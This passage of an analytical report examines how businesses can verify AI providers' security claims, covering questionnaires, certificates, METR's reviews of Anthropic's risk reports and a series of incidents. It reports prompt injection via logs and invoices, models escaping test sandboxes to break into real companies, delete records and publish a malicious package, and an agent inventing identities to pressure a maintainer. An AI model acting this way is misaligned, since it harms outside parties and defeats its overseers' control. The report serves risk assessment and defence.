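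Access programmes are the easiest to study. When more qualified organisations apply than a developer can admit at once, the developer could admit them in random order and count the serious flaws each group fixes over the next three months. If the early group fixes many more, the programme helps defenders, and the difference measures how much waiting delays fixes at qualified organisations such as hospitals and water companies. The developer would also need to count leaked logins and misuse by admitted customers, since one stolen account could undo much of the benefit.

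## Whether customers can check what providers tell them

Suppose the insurer's file on its claims assistant contains a completed security questionnaire, two certificates and a model card. How useful the duty to collect this evidence is depends on the quality of the evidence. All of these documents could be genuine even if nobody outside the model provider had ever tested the model.

### Questionnaires, certificates and the registry

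The questionnaire would probably be the AI-CAIQ, the AI version of the Cloud Security Alliance's self-assessment. A supplier can post its answers in STAR, the Alliance's public registry. This earns the supplier STAR for AI Level 1, which involves no third-party audit, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*.

The supplier can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, a service that scores them with a language model and suggests improvements. The Alliance introduced the service in 2025 for ordinary cloud questionnaires, as THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reported, and later extended it to AI. Software like this can detect vague or missing answers but not false ones. If a model provider wrote that it tests every new release by attacking it with hidden instructions and keeps the results,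 the answer would presumably score well whether or not the tests took place.

Level 2 adds assessment by outsiders. When the Cloud Security Alliance launched it in November 2025, a supplier needed a scored questionnaire and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* page now also lists routes that use ISO 27001 or SOC 2, again with a scored questionnaire. The ISO routes all earn the same badge, so the insurer has to open the listing to see which certificate supports it.

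| Instrument | Who examines the supplier | What they examine | Does anyone have to test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ (Level 1) | Nobody outside the supplier | The supplier describes its own controls | No |
| Valid-AI-ted | A language model | The quality of the written answers | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | Whether the company has a system for managing AI | No |
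| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | Controls over a system that the company describes; a Type II report covers how they worked over a period | No |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | A certification body or accounting firm, plus Valid-AI-ted | One of the certificates or reports, and the questionnaire | No |

An ISO 42001 auditor may well ask for the provider's test records. But the provider can keep its certificate even if its model obeyed half the hidden instructions in those tests, as long as the provider recorded the result and someone with authority accepted the risk. The certificate is still worth having, because a company with no process for managing AI is unlikely to test its models well. However, the insurer can't use it to predict how the model will treat a forged invoice.

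A SOC 2 report on the application company's servers doesn't cover the model provider, and a certificate for one of a provider's products may not cover the one the insurer uses.

Few companies reached Level 2 in its first months. The Cloud Security Alliance announced in October 2025 that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted ISO 42001 certificates, which are only part of what Level 2 requires. A month later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first two companies to complete it. Andesite AI became the third on 28 January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026). Microsoft trains some of its own models, but Zendesk sells customer-service software and Andesite sells security software, so at that point no company whose main business is training models had a Level 2 listing. The total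 has probably grown since the Alliance opened the extra routes, and a buyer would do better to look up its own provider than to rely on this count.

### How much providers publish

None of these instruments requires a test of the model, so a customer might turn to what the provider publishes about it. The most systematic measure of what providers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators.

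Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a mean score of 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet, so the fall doesn't by itself show that companies were publishing less.

Participation is better evidence of a decline, because the new indicators don't change how it is measured. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024, but the researchers had to write the two companies' 2025 reports from public information.

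Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Most companies also scored poorly on training data. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for information about how they built their models. This may be because business buyers ask for more information, but four companies are a small sample, and one of them may account for much of the gap.

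The index has two limits for a buyer like the insurer. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), it covers models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. Their developers have all released newer models since. The index also gives credit for publishing information, so a provider that published a wrong error rate could score as well as one that published the right one.

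Providers publish even less about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined thirty agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25, and none from third-party tests for 23. An insurer that let its claims assistant send payments would be using it as an agent, the type of product for which customers have the least published information to check.

Providers may be sharing some of the missing information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) tracks how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. It found uneven progress and warned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure. That helps regulators, but customers have to trust that the regulator has read the material and would act on it.

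### What METR found behind Anthropic's public reports

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, has seen more of Anthropic's private evidence than any customer is likely to see. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, and METR has reviewed fuller versions of several of them, so readers can compare the public reports with METR's conclusions.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of the August 2026 report for METR. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing. METR changed no conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

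Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

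The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to correct the mistake.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, which is separate from the safeguards on a product like the claims assistant. The insurer can therefore learn little about its own exposure from the finding. But the finding is a reason not to accept any provider's public description of its safeguards without question, even when the main conclusion is sound.

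METR (2026) had found a simpler error in the previous report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, and the summary counted one missing answer as a "no", which mattered because the sample was small. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Miscounts like this are probably more typical than lies, and an outsider can catch them only by looking at the data behind the summary.

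#### Wider access and more redactions

METR's next project went much further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much faster the company was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

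Under the terms in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could tell the public that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. A customer who reads such a disclosure knows which conclusions it is taking on trust and can give them less weight.

The case also shows how a true statement can mislead. Anthropic's public report acknowledged a large speed-up in research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, which is closer to two than most readers would have imagined. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models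 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic can take away any powers it has. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of them.

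METR has published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked, which is decent evidence that the ties between them haven't silenced it. The objection about METR's powers is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Anthropic would have the most reason to end that access when a finding was serious enough for customers to need it.

### What each kind of access can reveal

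How much auditors can find depends on what the provider lets them access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes the main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends queries and reads the answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. The auditor can then work out which changes to an invoice would mislead the model most, instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability the provider suppressed comes back. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the provider's own test results.

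The table separates paper records from live systems, because the two can disagree.

| What the auditor can reach | Faults it can find | Faults it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Errors on the auditor's own files; known attacks that work; changes in behaviour | A hidden trigger that nobody happens to type; abilities that the tests don't draw out |
| Weights and internal calculations | Attacks too subtle to find by guessing; suppressed abilities | A broken filter outside the model; careless handling of customers' data |
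| Documents and internal test results | Tests that never took place; miscounted results; training data from doubtful sources | Anything that the provider recorded wrongly or not at all |
| Logs, staff and live systems | Safeguards that don't run where the documents say they do | Rare events outside the sample |

In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so METR couldn't tell from these queries alone how much more it might be able to do. METR also drew on past trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

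Other faults are almost impossible to detect from outside. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider testing the public product would presumably have found the filters working, and the design documents would have described them correctly. To find the gap, someone had to compare where the filters ran with where the conversations took place. Anthropic found and disclosed the gap after eleven months.

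Preparing material for an auditor can reveal faults before the auditor reads it. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for similar cases and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in August, staff preparing material for METR found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

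### What a customer can test for itself

The application company behind the claims assistant has only black-box access to the model, but it can still answer some of the insurer's most practical questions. It can measure how often the model summarises old claim files correctly, how often it refuses a legitimate request and whether it gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

The application company can also detect an unannounced change to the model. Suppose it runs the same 400 files every month, and experienced handlers accept 380 of the summaries in January but only 360 in February. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, so the company has good reason to ask whether the provider changed the model. A drop from 380 to 376 could easily be chance, because the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

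Tests for rare failures need more care, because a model that passes all of them may still fail occasionally. Suppose the application company hides instructions in 300 invoices and the model obeys none of them. A common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of tests, which gives 1 per cent here. The company can then be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred such instructions would succeed. That could still mean dozens of overpayments from a few thousand forged invoices. The result also covers only the tricks that the testers tried.

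The insurer can run most of these tests through the assistant, without an API of its own. But it can't tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the software around it, so it will need the application company to find out.

A customer cannot learn by querying a model whether the provider deletes prompts when it promised to, who can copy the weights, or whether the training data included stolen medical records. The customer also cannot confirm that the provider carried out the red teaming described in the model card. The customer can repeat a few of the attacks, and if they succeed easily, it has reason to doubt the card. If they fail, the provider may have tested thoroughly or may have been lucky.

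A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment and says such detection may be more common than it believes. The insurer has an advantage because it can use real closed claims, which look less like a test than cases a laboratory would write.

### Why providers withhold detail, and a shared audit

Providers have three main reasons to withhold detail, and they don't all lead to the same remedy.

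The first reason is security, since published weaknesses can help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold examples of failed monitoring from the public, but not from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A competitor could learn a great deal from how a provider trains its models, and quite a lot from internal figures on the pace of its research. But the secrecy also covers facts that would embarrass the provider without helping a competitor much, and a customer can't tell which kind was redacted. METR's right to disclose whether the redactions mattered is a sensible way to address this.

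The third reason is the number of customers. If a provider had 5,000 enterprise customers and each sent its own version of the 320-question AI-CAIQ, the provider would have to write 1.6 million answers, and many of the people writing them would be security staff taken away from more important work. The STAR registry solves this problem by letting the provider answer once and making the result available to everyone, but it doesn't check whether the answers are true.

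A single independent audit that all customers could use would deal with all three. The auditor would see the confidential material, test the model and publish its conclusions. METR's work at Anthropic, which took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours, gives a rough idea of the effort involved. If 5,000 customers split those hours to do their own checks, each would have about 13 minutes, too little to learn anything useful about a provider's internal records.

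Competing providers have also accepted the same outside assessor, at least for a pilot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

That pilot wasn't about customers' security, so an audit for enterprises would need a different scope. For an insurer, it would be most useful if the auditor:

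- tested the model against hidden instructions in documents, and published the rate at which they succeeded;
- compared a sample of the provider's AI-CAIQ answers with its records and live systems;
- checked that the provider deletes customers' prompts on schedule;
- repeated the tests after each major model change;
- disclosed any redaction that affected a conclusion.

The audit would also create a new weakness, because customers who relied on it would all miss the faults that the auditor missed. If 5,000 customers each tested a little, some of them might find those faults. The provider would probably pay for the audit, too, and could choose an auditor known to be lenient. Customers would do better to choose the auditor through a body such as the Cloud Security Alliance, replace it every few years and keep running their own tests on their own files. The insurer would still need separate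 evidence about the application company, because an audit of the model would not cover that company's filters and permissions.

A small model provider might find all this too expensive. It could reasonably start with a narrower audit covering only the tests and the deletion of prompts.

### What would settle the matter

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody seems to have published a count of how often providers' answers to questionnaires like the AI-CAIQ are wrong. METR's reviews show that a careful outsider can find errors and omissions at one company, but that company is unusually willing to give outsiders access.

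An auditor could produce that count, for example by drawing fifty answers at random from each of twenty providers and checking them against records, live systems and what staff say. If thirty of the 1,000 answers were wrong, most of them slightly out of date, the insurer could reasonably rely on a questionnaire for a low-risk tool. If 150 were wrong and many of those concerned testing, the insurer should treat a questionnaire as little more than a list of things to ask about. The auditor could also compare the Valid-AI-ted scores of the true and false answers. If the false ones scored just as well, buyers should stop treating the badge as evidence that the answers are true.

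A second experiment would show how much access auditors need. A provider could plant twenty known faults in a test copy of its model and the systems around it, such as a hidden trigger phrase, a filter that skips one type of file and a miscounted safety result. It would then give three teams the same number of hours to find them. The first team could only query the model, the second would also have the weights, and the third would have documents and logs as well. Some faults, like the miscounted result, can't be found through queries, so the teams should be compared on the faults that affect what the model does. If the team with only queries found nearly all of those, customers could do much of the checking themselves and providers would have a fair case for keeping the weights private. If it found half, a customer that approved a model based on its own tests would know roughly how much it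 was likely to have missed.

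## Whether customers carry out their audits, and what incidents show

A customer can use its suppliers' evidence only if it asks for it, and most British businesses don't. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), only 15 per cent of 2,112 businesses said they had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers.

### What customers say they do

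Large businesses do much more than small ones, but fewer than half of them review their suppliers.

| Practice | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Formally reviewed risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |
| Formally reviewed risks from the wider supply chain | 6% | 24% |
| Require suppliers to hold a certificate or accreditation | 11% | 41% |
| Considered security "to a large extent" when buying software | 22% | 69% |
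| Keep a list of critical assets | 29% | 70% |
| Have adopted some AI tools | 21% | 45% |

The second row matters most for AI. Our insurer deals only with the application company, so the model provider is part of the insurer's wider supply chain, which only a quarter of large businesses check. The figure for certificates is more encouraging because it has risen among large businesses, from 21 per cent a year earlier.

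The survey also included a new question about AI, and 31 per cent of businesses said they were using, adopting or considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had practices for managing AI's security risks, 38 per cent planned to introduce them within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to. The share with such practices may be higher among businesses that had adopted AI, since the group includes some that were only considering it. But it would be about 35 per cent at most, even if every business with such practices had already adopted AI.

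Many buyers rely on reputation instead. When buying software, 38 per cent of businesses didn't treat security as a major concern, because they bought from established companies. Checking doesn't always change the decision. At one medium-sized wholesale or retail business, an employee pointed out that a new customer database didn't support multi-factor login, but the company adopted the database anyway.

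All these figures are self-reported. The interviewers spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security at each business, but 22 per cent of them didn't know whether the business had cyber insurance. The sample included only 155 large businesses, so the 48 per cent figure could easily be off by eight points either way. A respondent could also truthfully claim to have AI "practices" if the business had only a one-page document telling staff to be careful.

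The National Cybersecurity Alliance and the company CybSafe polled 6,500 people in seven countries, and 43 per cent said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. Among AI users, 58 per cent had received no training on the security or privacy risks. The 43 per cent figure may be too low, because some people probably hid behaviour that could get them into trouble.

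Security vendors publish figures that are more alarming but harder to use. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026) promotes a guide from Sygnia, a company that responds to cyberattacks. Sygnia surveyed 600 IT and security leaders, and 73 per cent of the decision-makers said their organisation wouldn't be fully ready for a significant attack the next day. A high figure is unsurprising, because few careful people would claim to be fully ready. The article also cites a finding that 67 per cent of executives believe unapproved AI tools have already caused a breach at their organisation, which measures what executives believe rather than how many breaches occurred. It also reports that 38 per cent of organisations have a comprehensive AI policy, but this doesn't show whether anyone follows the policy.

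These figures do not show how many organisations keep a list of their AI tools, log prompts or test a tool before using it, although the AI Controls Matrix asks customers for evidence of such work. A better survey would collect the records themselves. If 200 businesses each supplied their list of approved AI tools and a month of network records, researchers could count the tools in use that were not on the lists.

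### Instructions hidden in a log

Incidents offer another way to find out whether the division of duties works, because someone can ask afterwards who should have stopped them.

Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three flaws that the security company's researchers found in Google's Gemini products. One was a prompt injection flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for companies that run systems on its cloud. The flaw allowed "log-to-prompt injection", in which an attacker gets a line of text into a system's log and the assistant treats it as an instruction when it later reads the log. The attack works like the hidden line in the repair invoice, except that no employee has to upload anything.

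Flaws in Google Gemini could expose private data, including users' locations and saved information, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025). Google fixed the flaws after Tenable reported them.

Google was best able to prevent this because it decides how the assistant treats a log. CoSAI's scheme would also hold Google accountable, as the developer of an application that retrieves text and passes it to a model. A customer could have limited the damage by restricting what the assistant could reach, but it couldn't have fixed the flaw or found it by reading Google's certificates. Google had the duty and the ability to prevent the flaw, but it still needed an outsider to find it.

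### Bad advice from Meta's own agent

An engineer at Meta used an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on a company forum, and the agent also posted a reply by itself, according to Bonifield, a reporter for The Verge. Its advice was wrong, and as a result Meta employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled".

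Meta built, ran and used the agent itself, so it had no supplier to blame. The agent posted to a forum without being asked, which is the kind of unexpected behaviour that customers should watch for under AIS-11, the AI Controls Matrix's control on agents. Having a second person check changes to data access might also have stopped the leak, whether the bad advice came from an agent or a colleague.

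Most employers worry about a different kind of leak, in which someone pastes a confidential file into a public chatbot. The staff survey suggests this happens often, but an employer may never learn of it, let alone publish an account.

### Four AI companies and one tester

In the most serious incidents of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of uninvolved organisations during security tests. All four companies had used the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models for security risks before release.

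Irregular gives a model a fictional company to attack and a hidden piece of information to find. The test networks should have been sealed, but some had a working internet connection, even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told there was none. In some tests, the fictional company's name also matched a real website's address.

| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned |
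|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents, the earliest in January | 30 July for three, September for the fourth |
| OpenAI | Exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used login details for it | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw at another company | 5 August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems in May, using guessed passwords or login details exposed online | 18 September |

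OpenAI (2026) stresses that its case here was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes the Hugging Face case, which it reports involved a previously unknown vulnerability, from Meta's and Anthropic's incidents, which came from configuration errors. A clearer division of duties might not have prevented an escape through an unknown flaw, but it could well have prevented the other incidents.

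#### Who should have checked

Like the insurer, the AI companies in these tests had bought a service from a specialist and relied on it to run its own systems properly. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

Irregular accepts part of the blame for missing a check that was its responsibility. It normally makes sure that a fictional target doesn't share a real company's name, and it attributes the lapse to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

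It is less clear who was responsible for the open internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open. Anthropic says that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Most likely, the companies had not settled whose job these checks were.

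Anthropic could have found the incidents earlier, because it already had the transcripts. It began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it found three of the incidents the day after it started. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching live would have had plenty of time to stop them. If one of the best-equipped customers left a supplier's logs largely unread, a control under which a mid-sized insurer must read its supplier's logs will probably need to set a deadline and name the person responsible.

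Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is frank about this. The company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", and its big security drive earlier in the year had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- block internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation;
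- confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere;
- tell the model what it must not do, for example "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that there is no internet;
- monitor the model's actions live and end the exercise if it goes out of bounds.

OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices, all of which would have been sensible terms for the original contracts. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) about Meta's incident went further and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported that the White House was then inviting the companies to discuss a voluntary testing framework.

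The insurer could face a small version of this problem in its own penetration test. If the outside tester uses an AI agent and the test copy of the claims system contains a real garage's web address, the agent might attack the garage's website. The contract should name the person who confirms that the test network is sealed, and the insurer should see that confirmation before the test begins.

#### How much was the model's fault

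In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. The models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September, after studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic had instead concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

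Only the model provider can correct that, because a testing company can seal a network but can't retrain the model. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent, which is a large improvement but still doesn't make an open connection safe.

Early accounts of an incident can also understate the damage. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

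Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Google said the incidents caused no damage, and it didn't count them as misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic revised a similar judgment only after several weeks and a range of experiments.

#### Organisations outside every contract

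The organisations whose systems the models entered were neither providers nor customers in these tests. Their weak passwords and exposed login details made the attacks easier, and ordinary security would probably have stopped some of the attacks. But no agreement between an AI company and its tester gave these organisations any say in how the tests worked.

The affected organisations also depended on the companies responsible to tell them. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the four AI companies about the problem in late July and that Google was the last to disclose it. Google made sure that the three affected companies knew but didn't think the incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked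 three other companies* (2026).

Other customers of the same tester needed the information as well as the victims. Anthropic's decision to search its own records shows how useful one company's disclosure can be to another. Telling only the victims is defensible if the flaw is fixed and no one else is at risk.

### A malicious package and a careful reviewer

One of Anthropic's incidents also involved a tampered component. During the exercise, Mythos 5 found setup instructions telling a fictional company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

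One of those systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The malicious code stole login details from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database. PyPI's own security systems removed the package.

A sealed test network would have prevented all of this. The security company could also have protected itself by not keeping useful login details on a machine that runs strangers' code. That was its responsibility, and it had the skills to do it. Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe.

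Checking a signature or a digital fingerprint, as the AI Controls Matrix requires for models, wouldn't have helped, because the attacker was also the package's maker. A company that downloads an open model has the same problem if the publisher has planted a hidden trigger in the weights.

A similar attack failed in July because someone read the code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running 122 tests of AI agents when an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, a precaution the security company's scanner lacked.

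AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It hadn't told them specifically not to use that access against real people. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the test, though its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff contained the incident within about an hour.

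Dividing responsibility between providers also failed in this incident. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Each provider could have tested its own model thoroughly and still missed how one agent might use what the other left behind.

### Where the duties failed

The table sorts the cases by the duty that would have done most to prevent them. The assignments come from the frameworks or the companies' own accounts, because the contracts aren't public.

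| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Had that party been given the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist obeyed text in a log | Google | Yes, under CoSAI's scheme |
| Meta's agent gave advice that exposed data | Meta | Yes, since it held every role |
| Test networks were open to the internet | Irregular and the AI companies | Apparently not settled between them |
| Fictional targets had real companies' names | Irregular | Yes, by its own usual practice |
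| A scanner exposed login details to a malicious package | The security company | Yes, for its own systems |
| AISI's agents targeted real people | AISI | Yes, but it relied on an outdated judgment |

In most of these cases, a party had both the duty and the means to carry it out. The open test networks are the best example of a duty left unassigned between two companies, and they probably did the most harm. That supports CoSAI's demand for a named owner, but the other rows show that naming an owner isn't enough.

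The missing safeguards were mostly familiar. In *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026), Tim Hudson, who heads the OpenSSL Corporation, argues for checking identities, granting as little access as possible, limiting outbound traffic and keeping verifiable logs. A limit on outbound traffic would have kept Irregular's tests inside their networks, but it wouldn't have made the models less reckless. A source told CNN (2026) that tests have to grow more complex as models improve, which leaves more room for mistakes.

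None of the six incidents clearly involved a duty given to someone who couldn't perform it. Such cases may still be common, since nobody reports it when, for example, an insurer fails an audit for lacking output filters it couldn't install. Inability may also partly explain why few small businesses review their suppliers, since many have nobody with the time or skill to do it.

Published incidents are also a selected sample. Four of the companies involved used the same tester, so their cases are closer to one failure than to four. Large AI developers and government institutes have the staff to investigate incidents and some reason to publish them. An insurer whose assistant leaked a medical report would have good reason to settle the matter quietly. In the British survey, only 40 per cent of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside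 the organisation.

Even the cases with good numbers don't give a general rate. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, set a hard task and used different models, so the difference between the rates doesn't show which organisation was more careful. Neither rate helps much in estimating how often such incidents happen in ordinary business use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

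## Who answers for an agent's actions, and who pays

Some of the agents in these incidents took actions that nobody had asked for. If the insurer's claims assistant did this with a policyholder's money, the policyholder would want the money back and the insurer would want a supplier to share the cost. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts, so its division of responsibilities binds a supplier only if the supplier has agreed to it or the law requires it.

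### Accountability by level of autonomy

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. As autonomy increases, accountability for an agent's behaviour moves from the organisation using it to the companies that built it.

| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do | Who is accountable for its behaviour | Evidence |
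|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | All the work | Supply information | The organisation using it | A list of permitted tools; ordinary logs |
| L1, human-initiated | Starts each action | Take single steps | The organisation using it | As for L0 |
| L2, human-approved | Approves plans | Act after approval | Application developer | Proof that the approval step works; override tests every quarter |
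| L3, human-supervised | Watches actively | Act within guardrails | Application developer | Proof that the guardrails work; override tests every quarter |
| L4, human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Application developer and agent provider | Permission reviews; full action logs; kill-switch tests monthly or after each deployment |
| L5, full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Make decisions across domains | Application developer and agent provider | As for L4, plus continuous monitoring and quarterly red teaming |

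The shift makes sense. At L1 a person starts every action, so a bad one is often that person's mistake. At L4 nobody is watching most of the time, and the developer's guardrails determine what the agent can do. But the organisation is still accountable for setting the agent's boundaries, deciding when it must refer a case to a person, and being able to step in. At L5, CoSAI also advises organisations to get contract clauses that make the agent provider accountable for the outcomes of its agent's decisions.

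Every autonomous agent needs a way for people to intervene immediately. The application developer builds it, and the organisation sets the rules for using it and trains its staff. CoSAI gives five tiers of intervention as an example.

| Tier | Trigger | Response time | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, soft guidance | The agent crosses a minor threshold | No fixed time | Software |
| T2, active redirection | The agent approaches a boundary | Under 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
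| T3, pause and review | The agent breaks a policy | Under 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| T4, immediate halt | The agent violates a safety rule | Under 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5, emergency shutdown | "Existential risk" | Immediate | Security chief or another executive |

The last two tiers are hard to take literally. A sleeping incident commander can't read an alert and stop an agent within ten seconds, and finding an executive would usually take longer. Software would have to stop the agent and then notify the commander or executive. The insurer could also hold every automatic payment for an hour to give a duty manager time to cancel a bad batch.

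### One assistant at two levels

Suppose the application company adds a payment feature to the claims assistant. The insurer first uses it at L2, so the assistant prepares each payment and sends it after a handler approves. A year later the insurer moves claims under £500 to L4. The assistant now pays those claims by itself, and handlers see only the cases it refers to them.

A claimant then hides an instruction in an £80 invoice, and the assistant pays £480.

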